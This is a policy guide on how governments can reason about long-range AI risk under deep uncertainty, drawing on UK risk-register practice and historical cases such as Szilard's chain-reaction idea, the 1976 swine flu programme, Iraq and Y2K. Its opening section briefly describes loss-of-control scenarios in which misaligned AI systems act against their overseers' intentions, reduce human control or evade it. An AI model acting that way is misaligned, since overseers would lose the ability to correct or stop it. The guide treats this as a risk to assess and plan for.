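# Reasoning about long-range AI risk under deep uncertainty: a guide for leaders and institutions

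## Why long-range AI risk is hard for institutions to handle

Long-range AI risk is the possibility of severe, large-scale harm from AI systems more capable or more widely deployed than today's. The harm may come in a few years or in several decades. Governments have founded institutes to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and have begun to mention AI in their registers of national risks. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) have published policies for containing the dangers of their own products. Experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

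The people who have to act on claims about long-range AI risk are seldom experts in the subject. A minister, or the head of a hospital trust or grid operator, may hear from one distinguished scientist that advanced AI may end in disaster and from another that the idea is a fantasy, and she has to settle a budget by the spring. Waiting for the scientists to agree is also a choice, and it may take a long time. Her usual procedures require estimates of probability and cost, but nobody can give her an estimate of either that both scientists would accept.

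### What the claims are

"Long-range AI risk" covers several distinct claims. The most discussed is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people can no longer correct or stop them. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* distinguishes two versions of this. In one, people hand over more and more control to misaligned systems, meaning systems whose aims differ from those their makers intended. In the other, AI systems actively reduce human control. The first can happen through a long series of decisions that each seemed convenient, even if no system escapes or is hostile.

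Misuse means that people use AI to do harm they could not otherwise do. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain or keep control of a state or an economy, perhaps because it no longer needs the cooperation of the soldiers, officials and workers such groups have always depended on. Gradual harms have no single moment of onset. The UK government's 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers several, including job losses that shrink the tax base, disinformation that wears down trust, and a market in which a few companies hold most of the data and computing power.

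Claims about long-range AI risk vary widely in the severity of the harm they describe. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) collects 28 crisis scenarios under four headings (loss of control, power concentration, AI with biology, AI with cyberattack) and grades each as national, globally catastrophic or existential. Only seven are graded existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The team chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, so the count doesn't indicate how probable an existential catastrophe is, but it does show how much of the subject concerns disasters that a country would survive.

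AI risks also differ widely in timing. AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening, while estimates of when systems that could escape human control will arrive range from a few years from now to never. So a leader who asks how likely "AI risk" is can't get a single answer. She might get a usable answer about AI-assisted fraud next year, and a very different kind of answer about extinction by 2100.

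### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. As Bun (2023) restates the distinction in a short policy article, *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, a decision-maker faces risk when the probabilities of the outcomes are known or can be estimated, and uncertainty when they cannot. A motor insurer with a million policies faces risk, because it can estimate quite well how many drivers will crash, though not which ones. A trade ministry that wonders whether a partner government will still honour a treaty in ten years faces Knightian uncertainty, because it can list the outcomes but has no stable frequency from which to estimate their probabilities.

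Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. A coastal city planning its sea defences for 2100 faces this problem. Its advisers disagree about how ice sheets behave, and therefore about the odds of each sea level, and its residents disagree about which districts are worth saving. The risk of losing control over AI involves the same three kinds of disagreement. Specialists disagree about whether advanced systems would acquire dangerous aims at all, what the odds of losing control are, and how much the interests of people not yet born should count.

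Risk-based regulation, the approach of the European Union's AI Act, sorts AI systems into tiers by how much risk they pose and regulates each tier accordingly. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where neither the probability nor the impact of a bad outcome can be calculated, so regulators have no basis for assigning them to a tier. The objection is sound for claims about the most severe risks but weaker for the rest, since banks can count AI-assisted frauds and regulators can test a hiring system for bias. Even under deep uncertainty, people who cannot agree on a number can often agree on which of two dangers is worse or which step in an argument to check.

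### Where the difficulty comes from

The most obvious obstacle is the lack of past cases. Institutions usually estimate the chance of an event from a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble it. Flood planners have river gauges and aviation regulators have crash records. AI has caused no catastrophes to count, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a technology had a 26 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, it would still go ten years without one about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Showing from the record alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly chance is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without a disaster. Both calculations assume that the technology stays the same, whereas AI changes from year to year.

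When statistics are missing, officials fall back on judgment. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords report on how the British state assesses disasters, found that the uncertainty in a likelihood estimate can then span at least a factor of ten. This finding covers risks in general, including terrorist attacks, with which governments have decades of experience.

Officials also find it hard to check technical claims. To judge what an AI system might do, they have to understand how developers train and test it, and the companies hold much of the evidence. Common measures would help, but a 2023 UK government evidence paper noted that no universally agreed measures of dangerous characteristics yet existed. Three years later, Mengesha and colleagues found that developers' published danger thresholds still differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a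 system has crossed one. Governments can borrow expertise, but they do not always give the experts full access to the material they are reviewing. The House of Lords committee heard that some of the scientific agencies that review Britain's national risk assessment lacked the security clearance to read all of it.

Even a perfect technical assessment would leave open philosophical questions that no experiment can settle, and the answers can change the estimated value of reducing a risk by orders of magnitude. A programme that removes a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction would save 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion or so people alive today. If one also counts the people who would be born in later centuries, and there would be a thousand times as many of them, the figure rises to about 800 million and the programme outranks nearly everything else a government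 does. If one instead discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, as a finance ministry might, a harm a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same harm today.

A further objection is that multiplying tiny chances by vast losses directs money to whoever can describe the largest disaster, however implausible (philosophers call this Pascal's mugging). This is a serious reason to distrust arguments that rest on a one-in-a-billion chance. The objection is much weaker if the chance is several per cent, as some experts believe, because protecting people alive today is then enough to justify action, and the puzzles about future generations hardly matter. How important these philosophical problems are therefore depends on the probability of disaster, which experts dispute.

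The subject is also politically charged. Companies that warn of danger are suspected of wanting publicity or rules that will burden their rivals, while people who play down the danger are suspected of protecting an investment. Governments have a stake too. In the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the UK government describes both the prospect of huge productivity gains and the dangers of AI, and warns that an arms race between countries may make agreement on misuse harder to reach. A ministry that counts on AI for growth and fears a rival's lead in it has reasons to prefer a low estimate of the risk. By 2026, governments and developers were openly disputing how much restraint to impose, and hardly anyone could offer an estimate without seeming to take a side.

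Last, the costs of precaution fall now and on identifiable people, while the benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen, which nobody sees. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, a government that spends money on preventing it has about a 95 per cent chance of leaving office after five years with nothing to show for the expense. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman made the same point to the House of Lords committee, and added that the public may come to see the preparation as waste. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, doubted that a minister for resilience would help, because such a minister would never have the rank to make the Treasury "spend more on something that is not happening".

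Some institutions, though, have an incentive to be too cautious. Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the same committee that regulators are held responsible for harms they fail to stop but not for benefits they prevent. An agency that licenses products may therefore be too cautious about AI while the finance ministry in the same government is not cautious enough.

### How a national risk register filters such risks out

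These difficulties show up in the rules a state uses to decide what to prepare for. Britain is a useful example because much of its procedure is public. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's classified list of the most serious dangers to the country, and its public version is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Officials describe each danger as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", score its likelihood and impact, and plot it on a grid. The head of the secretariat that compiled the NSRA told the House of Lords committee that it was the starting point for all the government's preparedness work, so the government may not plan for a danger that is left off the grid.

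According to Mengesha and colleagues, the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year, and so excludes the kind of danger that advanced AI poses. The government's guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, supports part of this. It requires "a credible possibility" that the event will occur within two years, which generally means evidence of at least a one-in-100,000 chance in the next year. (In one place the guide gives this figure as 0.00001 per cent, which is a hundred times too small.) Officials may include a deliberate attack scenario without a probability if there is credible evidence that someone has the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable.

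Risks that miss these thresholds go "under review". The guide lists several possible reasons for this, and the most telling is that "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess" the risk. A danger can therefore be missing from the finished list because it is small or because nobody knows how large it is, and a reader who sees only that list cannot tell which. For AI, the lack of evidence is probably the more important reason, since some published forecasts put the danger far above one in 100,000.

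However, the 2026 account is out of date on the time horizon, which has changed more than once. The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* covered the next five years, though its grids left out long-term trends such as technological advances. The 2019 assessment, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* examined, covered two years. That shorter period drew heavy criticism. "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer," Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute added that a register needs to record the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely, and considered its absence a blind spot.

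The government then extended the assessment period from two years to five for non-malicious risks, a change that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed in 2023. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) confirms that the period is now five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts, on the ground that malicious threats change faster. It is unclear whether the one-in-100,000 floor still applies, because the lowest likelihood band on the published grid is "<0.2%", with no lower limit. Even with the longer period, a danger with no chance of occurring in the next five years and a 20 per cent chance in the fifteen after that would still fail the test.

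For AI, how the government sorts risks into types now matters more than either threshold. It separates acute risks, events that call for an emergency response, from chronic ones, which wear a country down over years. It places AI with the chronic risks, next to climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a separate method without the likelihood grid. This is defensible because, as the *Chronic Risks Analysis* explains, probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic, enduring dangers. The analysis used futures workshops and systems thinking instead. But the classification fits gradual harms much better than it fits a sudden loss of control. The analysis's AI entry covers misuse, bias, jobs, market concentration and the arms race, but does not mention loss of control.

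An opposition MP raised this gap in February 2026, when he asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply of the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government keeps all risks under review. The fuller text on Parallel Parliament adds that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does include loss of control. The British government has therefore recognised the danger, but on a specialist department's list rather than in the document that drives emergency planning. The 2026 rules partly connect AI risk to that planning, because the officials responsible for each acute risk must now show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse.

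A risk register without thresholds would be useless, and this one is already long. It listed 38 risks in 2020, which a former national security adviser thought too many to guide spending, and it now lists 87, plus eight linked scenarios. The official who defended the two-year horizon before the House of Lords committee argued, correctly, that assessors can describe a danger in more detail over a shorter period. But people are wrong to assume that any danger missing from the register must be small. Officials may have left it out because they judged it small, because it lay too far ahead, or because they could not assess it, and only the first reason is reassuring.

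### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI risk while the evidence is poor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the fullest official review of that evidence, written with more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is good risk bad policy, which may achieve nothing or do damage of its own, but if they wait, they risk a harm that earlier action would have prevented.

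The dilemma is hard to escape because governments cannot tell in advance how fast AI will progress. A summary of the report by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, updated in June 2026, gives three possibilities for the years to 2030: progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. If progress stalls, waiting does little harm and early rules may be a needless burden. If it accelerates, it may be too late for easy precautions by the time the studies are finished. Governments would then have the least time to collect evidence when it would be most valuable.

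Waiting is risky, even though it requires nobody to act, because some kinds of evidence arrive only with the harm itself. If the most severe claims are true, proof of the danger would come too late to use. Acting early is also risky, because a poorly targeted law creates agencies, contracts and habits that outlast the reason for them. Both errors can be hard to undo, and how hard depends on the particular measure and danger.

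### Two ways to get it wrong, and why the middle is no refuge

Institutions under this kind of pressure tend to make one of two errors. They may dismiss a risk claim without examining it, or treat a lack of proof as proof of safety. Or they may accept a dramatic claim uncritically, acting on it without checking its reasoning, its evidence or the consequences of being wrong. Selective quotation of official findings can encourage either error. In its 2023 evidence paper, the UK government found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, and noted in the next sentence that many experts thought this highly unlikely. Neither statement is very informative by itself, because there is insufficient evidence to rule out a great many things, and "highly unlikely" can describe a probability that no one would tolerate in a nuclear power station.

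Leaders can avoid both errors, at least in what they say. In a speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, discussed autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He acknowledged the risk of hype and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but held that "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

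When advisers disagree, a committee has no general reason to split the difference, even if doing so seems cautious. The midpoint depends on which advisers are consulted, and any of them can shift it toward their own view by taking a more extreme position. It also depends on how the estimates are averaged. If one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent and another at 50 per cent, the ordinary average is about 25 per cent, while the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for numbers so far apart, is about 0.7 per cent. Those two figures call for quite different policies.

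Compromise between measures can also fail. Half a sea wall costs a lot of money and keeps out no flood. An institution that announces an AI safety unit but gives it no staff or powers takes on some of the expense of precaution, gets very little of the protection, and may feel safer than it did before. Averaging the views of people who dismiss a claim and people who accept it uncritically produces another unexamined opinion, because neither group has examined the claim. The right answer may be close to one of the extremes, and for some AI claims it very probably is.

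### AI in late 2026

The present state of AI shapes how institutions approach long-range risk, though it does not settle the long-range question. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of possible futures for testing policy, opens by observing that the most advanced systems have already transformed software development and cybersecurity and that millions of ordinary people use them throughout the day. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports that capabilities have continued to improve and that evidence of real-world harm from malicious use and malfunctions is increasing. The change in cyberattacks is clear enough for the British register's planners to work with, since AI automates part of the job, speeds it up and lets less skilled attackers take part.

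Control over the most capable AI systems still depends largely on developers' promises. Several developers have adopted if-then commitments, which are promises to take specified safety measures if a system reaches a specified capability. These commitments are voluntary and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, competition puts pressure on them. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, revised its policy so that any slowdown on its part depends on verifiable measures by its rivals. California's frontier AI law, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's, which will apply from January 2027, both require developers to report serious incidents to the state. How the state should respond to these reports, and which office should do so, is still mostly unspecified.

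## What dismissal and uncritical acceptance have cost in past cases

Governments have dismissed warnings that turned out to be right and acted on warnings that turned out to be wrong, and people have died from both mistakes. Four questions make the cases comparable: what people knew at the time, how advisers described the uncertainty to whoever had to decide, what that person decided, and whether anyone could change the decision later. The outcome is left out because it is not a reliable sign of how carefully the decision was made.

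### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. According to the report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned people who hoped to get power from transmuting atoms that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". He had a good reason. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and he argued that accelerating the protons took more energy than the splitting released (from a newspaper story of the time, recounted in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*).

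That argument was correct, but it applied only to protons. Rutherford went further when he said that scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercial scale. *Atomic Transmutation* itself predicted that the neutron, discovered the year before, would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it and nobody has to spend energy forcing it in.

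Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, read about the speech in London. He later recalled realizing, as he crossed a street, that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would double at each step. Eighty doublings would split about 10^24 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. He knew of no such element. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and failed to raise the £2,000 he wanted for testing the elements one by one. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a historical website, describes as a patent for the atomic bomb. That description is generous, because much of the specification relied on reactions that do not work and particles nobody had observed.

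Szilard wanted the British government to keep the patent secret. In September 1935 he explained his ideas to the army's director of radiological research, and on 8 October the War Office (1935) replied that "there appears to be no reason to keep the specification secret". The Admiralty accepted the patent four months later. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium splits when neutrons strike it. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, quotes Szilard's reaction that the news "revives all the hopes and fears" he had had in 1934 and 1935. The first atomic bomb exploded less than twelve years after the Leicester speech.

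It is difficult to say how much harm this dismissal did. The idea the War Office refused lacked its essential component, and the refusal was easy to reverse. If Szilard had got his £2,000, he might have found fission several years earlier, but German physicists might then have had several more years to work on a bomb. The case is therefore poor evidence that dismissal is harmful, though it is very good evidence that a leading expert can be right about a calculation and wrong about how much it rules out.

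### British planning for the wrong pandemic

Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials also knew that other viruses could cause epidemics, since the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS had done so in 2003 and 2012. But planners had never seen a coronavirus kill on the scale of influenza, and they treated that record as a guide to the worst a coronavirus could do. Their scenario for pandemic influenza allowed for up to 750,000 British deaths, while the public register of 2017 gave a figure of up to 100 for other emerging infectious diseases.

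A minister who read those two numbers would have prepared for influenza, as the government did. Its 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. Britain therefore had little capacity for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine when Covid-19 arrived. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. By then, more than 200,000 people in Britain had died with the disease. The inquiry said better plans would have prevented some of the human and economic harm, but did not claim they would have saved everyone who died. Mengesha and colleagues go further, arguing that the response was ineffective because planners failed to anticipate transmission without symptoms. That is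 too sweeping, since the response included a successful vaccination campaign.

The government could have revised the plan at any time. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, and the exercise raised questions about quarantine, but the 2011 strategy was still in force in 2020. This case is more troubling than Rutherford's because he made one remark, whereas hundreds of competent people maintained a mistaken assumption for nine years while believing they were well prepared.

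### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a European Environment Agency report, describes why American scientists expected an epidemic. New strains usually appeared at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next. One theory held that major epidemics came every eleven years, and another that virulent strains returned every sixty or seventy. Both seemed to predict an epidemic around 1977, but the eleven-year theory was based on only three epidemics, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and would have put the next one in 1979.

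The warning became more certain as officials passed it upwards. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. The budget office asked how probable an epidemic was and whether the scientists agreed. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next health secretary in 1978, found that nobody had given President Gerald Ford a numerical estimate of that probability. Ford met the leading experts on 24 March, and they unanimously favoured vaccinating the whole population. He said later, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." Many of the experts felt afterwards that he had made up his mind before the meeting.

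A member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Sencer and a few colleagues reportedly discussed this during a break and rejected it, because people would fall ill while the doses were being delivered. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 clinics had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. A British team later infected six volunteers with the virus, and although four developed only minor symptoms and two had none, the American programme still went ahead.

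The 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme reached about 40 million of some 200 million people. The CDC suspended it in December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse and sometimes kill. By mid-December the agency's interim count was 107 reported cases, including six deaths, and the rate was at least five times higher among the vaccinated. The CDC later estimated about one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 400 additional cases in all. The swine flu epidemic never came. Federal, state and local agencies had spent more than $120 million on the programme, and the federal government paid another $83 million to people who sued it.

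Yet the decision to make the vaccine was probably right. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a 5 per cent chance of a repeat meant 3,500 expected deaths. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that Ford overreacted, given what scientists believed and what was at stake. Neustadt and Fineberg identified the mistake as one of timing. Officials decided in March both to manufacture the vaccine and to give it to everyone, although they only had to settle the manufacturing then. They could have stored the vaccine and decided later whether to begin vaccinations, which reached 40 million people and could not be undone.

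### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

Many people died because American and British leaders accepted the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The suspicion was reasonable, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden weapons programmes from inspectors in the 1990s. But the inspectors had left in 1998, and later evidence was thin. Much of the case on biological weapons came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed.

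Officials described this evidence to the public with much more confidence than it deserved. The American National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It noted that State Department analysts saw no compelling case for a revived nuclear programme, but the version released to the public dropped many of the caveats. In Britain, Tony Blair claimed in his foreword to the government's dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The official Butler review later criticised the dossier for not making the limits of the intelligence clear.

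UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, found no weapons stockpiles and asked for months more to continue their work. The United States and its allies instead invaded in March 2003. Investigators also found no stockpiles after the invasion, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. The war killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians and about 4,500 American troops. Prolonging the inspections would have delayed an irreversible step while keeping the option of invading later.

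In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind connected this episode with the doctrine of the title. By Suskind's account, Vice-President Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as though it were certain. A government that followed this rule for a hundred separate threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real, should expect about 99 of its responses to address threats that were not real. The rule also ignores the harm that a response can do. A 1 per cent chance of nuclear terrorism justifies considerable effort, but not everything that a certainty would justify, and how much it justifies depends on the decision rule used.

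Cheney's doctrine cannot fully explain the failure over Iraq, because most intelligence officials thought the weapons very probably existed, and so overestimated the probability. The doctrine would have made that probability almost irrelevant, which is a separate mistake, and an institution can make both at once.

### The Year 2000 problem

For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Everyone accepted that the fault existed, but people disagreed about how many important systems would fail and whether the failures would spread. Engineers could not say, and governments and companies paid for repairs usually estimated to have cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

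People still disagree about whether the spending prevented a disaster or was unnecessary. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from fixes that suppliers had made for other customers. They can also point to errors that the repairs missed, such as a date error in Sheffield that made a hospital computer miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

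The lack of major computer failures on 1 January 2000 is consistent with both the view that repairs prevented them and the view that the threat was exaggerated. Better evidence comes from the number and severity of faults engineers found in testing, and from what happened to similar systems that nobody fixed. On that basis, the core repairs look necessary, but the value of the last few billions spent is unknown. If that extra spending was a mistake, it was a mild one, because it had a fixed end date and left many organisations with newer systems and a list of what they owned.

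### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Single cases cannot show which error is more common. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find out how often precaution is mistaken, and Hansen and Tickner retell the study in their chapter. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted. They then checked each case against the judgment of international scientific panels or, failing that, national agencies or published research. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the risk was not there.

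Only four of the 88 passed. The full list of cases breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy created a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
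| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three genuine false alarms were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, and that these are "few and far between" compared with cases where governments ignored a real danger.

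The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The definition favours precaution, because an alarm counts as false only after science has shown the suspected hazard to be harmless. If all 32 unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent of all cases. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also challenged the cases classed as real, objecting that the team had treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and had taken disputed statistical associations as proof of causation. The 28 cases classed as real do include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but maintain that false alarms are rare.

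The way the cases were selected is a more serious problem than the way they were classified. Most of the 88 cases came from four works, including polemics against health scares. These works presumably cover disputes that readers would recognise, so they are unlikely to include a needless rule that burdened a small industry for thirty years with little public attention. The sample therefore shows that the critics made many bad accusations, but not how often precautionary rules are mistaken. Estimating that would require sampling from all precautionary decisions without knowing how they turned out. The comparison with ignored dangers has the same weakness, because the agency's first volume of case studies consisted entirely of warnings that governments had wrongly ignored.

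The review is more useful on the harm false alarms do. Hansen and Tickner suggest that authorities can catch over-regulation quickly, as they did within one winter in the swine flu case. Food irradiation is a counterexample. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. Consumers lost little in those fifteen years, because cleaner factories could also make food safer. A mistaken restriction tends to do little harm when people can get the same benefit another way.

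### Signs of each error

The cases have enough in common to suggest what a reviewer should look for. Signs of dismissal include:

- Someone uses a sound argument against one route to the harm as if it closed every route.
- The worst case in the plan is no worse than the worst case on record.
- People cite a lack of evidence of harm without asking how thoroughly anyone has looked.
- Exercises expose gaps in a plan and nobody is obliged to change it.

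Uncritical acceptance leaves different traces:

- The claim grows more certain as it moves up the hierarchy, although no new evidence has arrived.
- Nobody states a probability, or officials treat a small one as a certainty because the stakes are high.
- Arguments that look independent rest on the same few events or the same informant.
- Dissent recorded in the full assessment is missing from the summary.
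- A single decision combines a step that officials could reverse with one that they could not.

These are signs that a claim was handled poorly, and they do not show whether it is true. A badly argued warning can be correct, so the right response to several of these signs is to examine the claim again.

### What precedents cannot show about AI

People who argue about AI often cite such cases, with those who fear the technology citing Rutherford and those who think the fears are exaggerated citing Iraq or the Year 2000. *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Grace examined whether the popular story of Szilard's foresight is true and whether it holds any lessons for AI. Such checking is worthwhile, but even an accurate story is weak evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

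Knowing how a decision turned out distorts people's judgment of it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated the ending they were given as more predictable than people who were told nothing did, even when that ending was false. Similarly, a reader who knows about Hiroshima finds Szilard's patent more convincing than a careful official could have in 1935.

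People also remember cases because of how they ended. Suppose that experts dismiss a thousand speculative ideas and are wrong about one. Historians will retell that one and forget the other 999, and their readers will think that experts are always wrong. Similarly, false alarms that do little harm leave hardly any record. Forecasters have underestimated recent progress in AI, but the evidence for that comes from their forecasts, and Rutherford's mistake doesn't strengthen it.

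Szilard had no working example of what he feared, while AI developers have systems that outsiders can test, so dismissing AI risk outright is harder to justify than dismissing Szilard's warning was in 1935. But physicists in 1939 could find out within a few months whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and no one has proposed a comparable experiment to settle whether people would lose control of advanced AI. The historical record also cannot include a case in which people wrongly dismissed a warning of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

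## Breaking a dramatic claim into parts that can be checked

A minister who hears that "AI has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity" cannot test the claim as it stands. It has no date, it doesn't define "ending", and nobody can rerun history to count how often people survive. But the claim depends on smaller claims about what AI systems will be able to do, how companies will use them, and whether people could correct a failure, and her staff can check some of these.

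They can take the claim apart in five steps:

1. Fix the outcome, the date and the conditions. "Ending humanity" might mean that everyone dies, or that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. A 10 per cent chance by 2030 is far more urgent than a 10 per cent chance by 2200. If the figure assumes that companies build a certain kind of system, it will be higher than the overall figure.
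2. Write out the causal steps between the present and the outcome, and judge each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.
3. Mark each step as observed, extrapolated or theoretical. An observed step has already happened somewhere, perhaps on a small scale. An extrapolated one continues a measured trend, and a theoretical one rests on an argument about systems that nobody has built.
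4. Ask what people would see if the step were false. If the claimant can't name anything, the step may still be true, but testing will not help anyone decide.
5. Separate the claim about the risk from the policy attached to it.

The fifth step matters because a policy's success depends on causal steps of its own. One official may accept the 10 per cent estimate and still oppose a pause in AI development because she expects less careful countries to continue. Another may think the chance is nearer 1 per cent and still want to fund monitoring because it is cheap. Staff should also show the written version to the person who made the claim, to avoid refuting an argument that person doesn't hold.

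### A forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. A physician writing in The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though "it might be 10 years", a period that is now almost over.

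Hinton predicted that software would read medical images better than doctors, and he recommended that people stop training radiologists. His recommendation relied on an unstated forecast that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could do this. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, points out that the prediction about software was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice on training depended on many things outside it.

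The capability forecast has been fairly accurate. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later products that beat doctors in benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. But their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital, and most models look for a single condition in a single type of image. More recently, El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* credited Hinton with foreseeing that software would match or exceed doctors' performance. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even software that is more reliable on average makes some mistakes a human would not.

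The labour forecast was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals cannot find enough of them. Mousa adds that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

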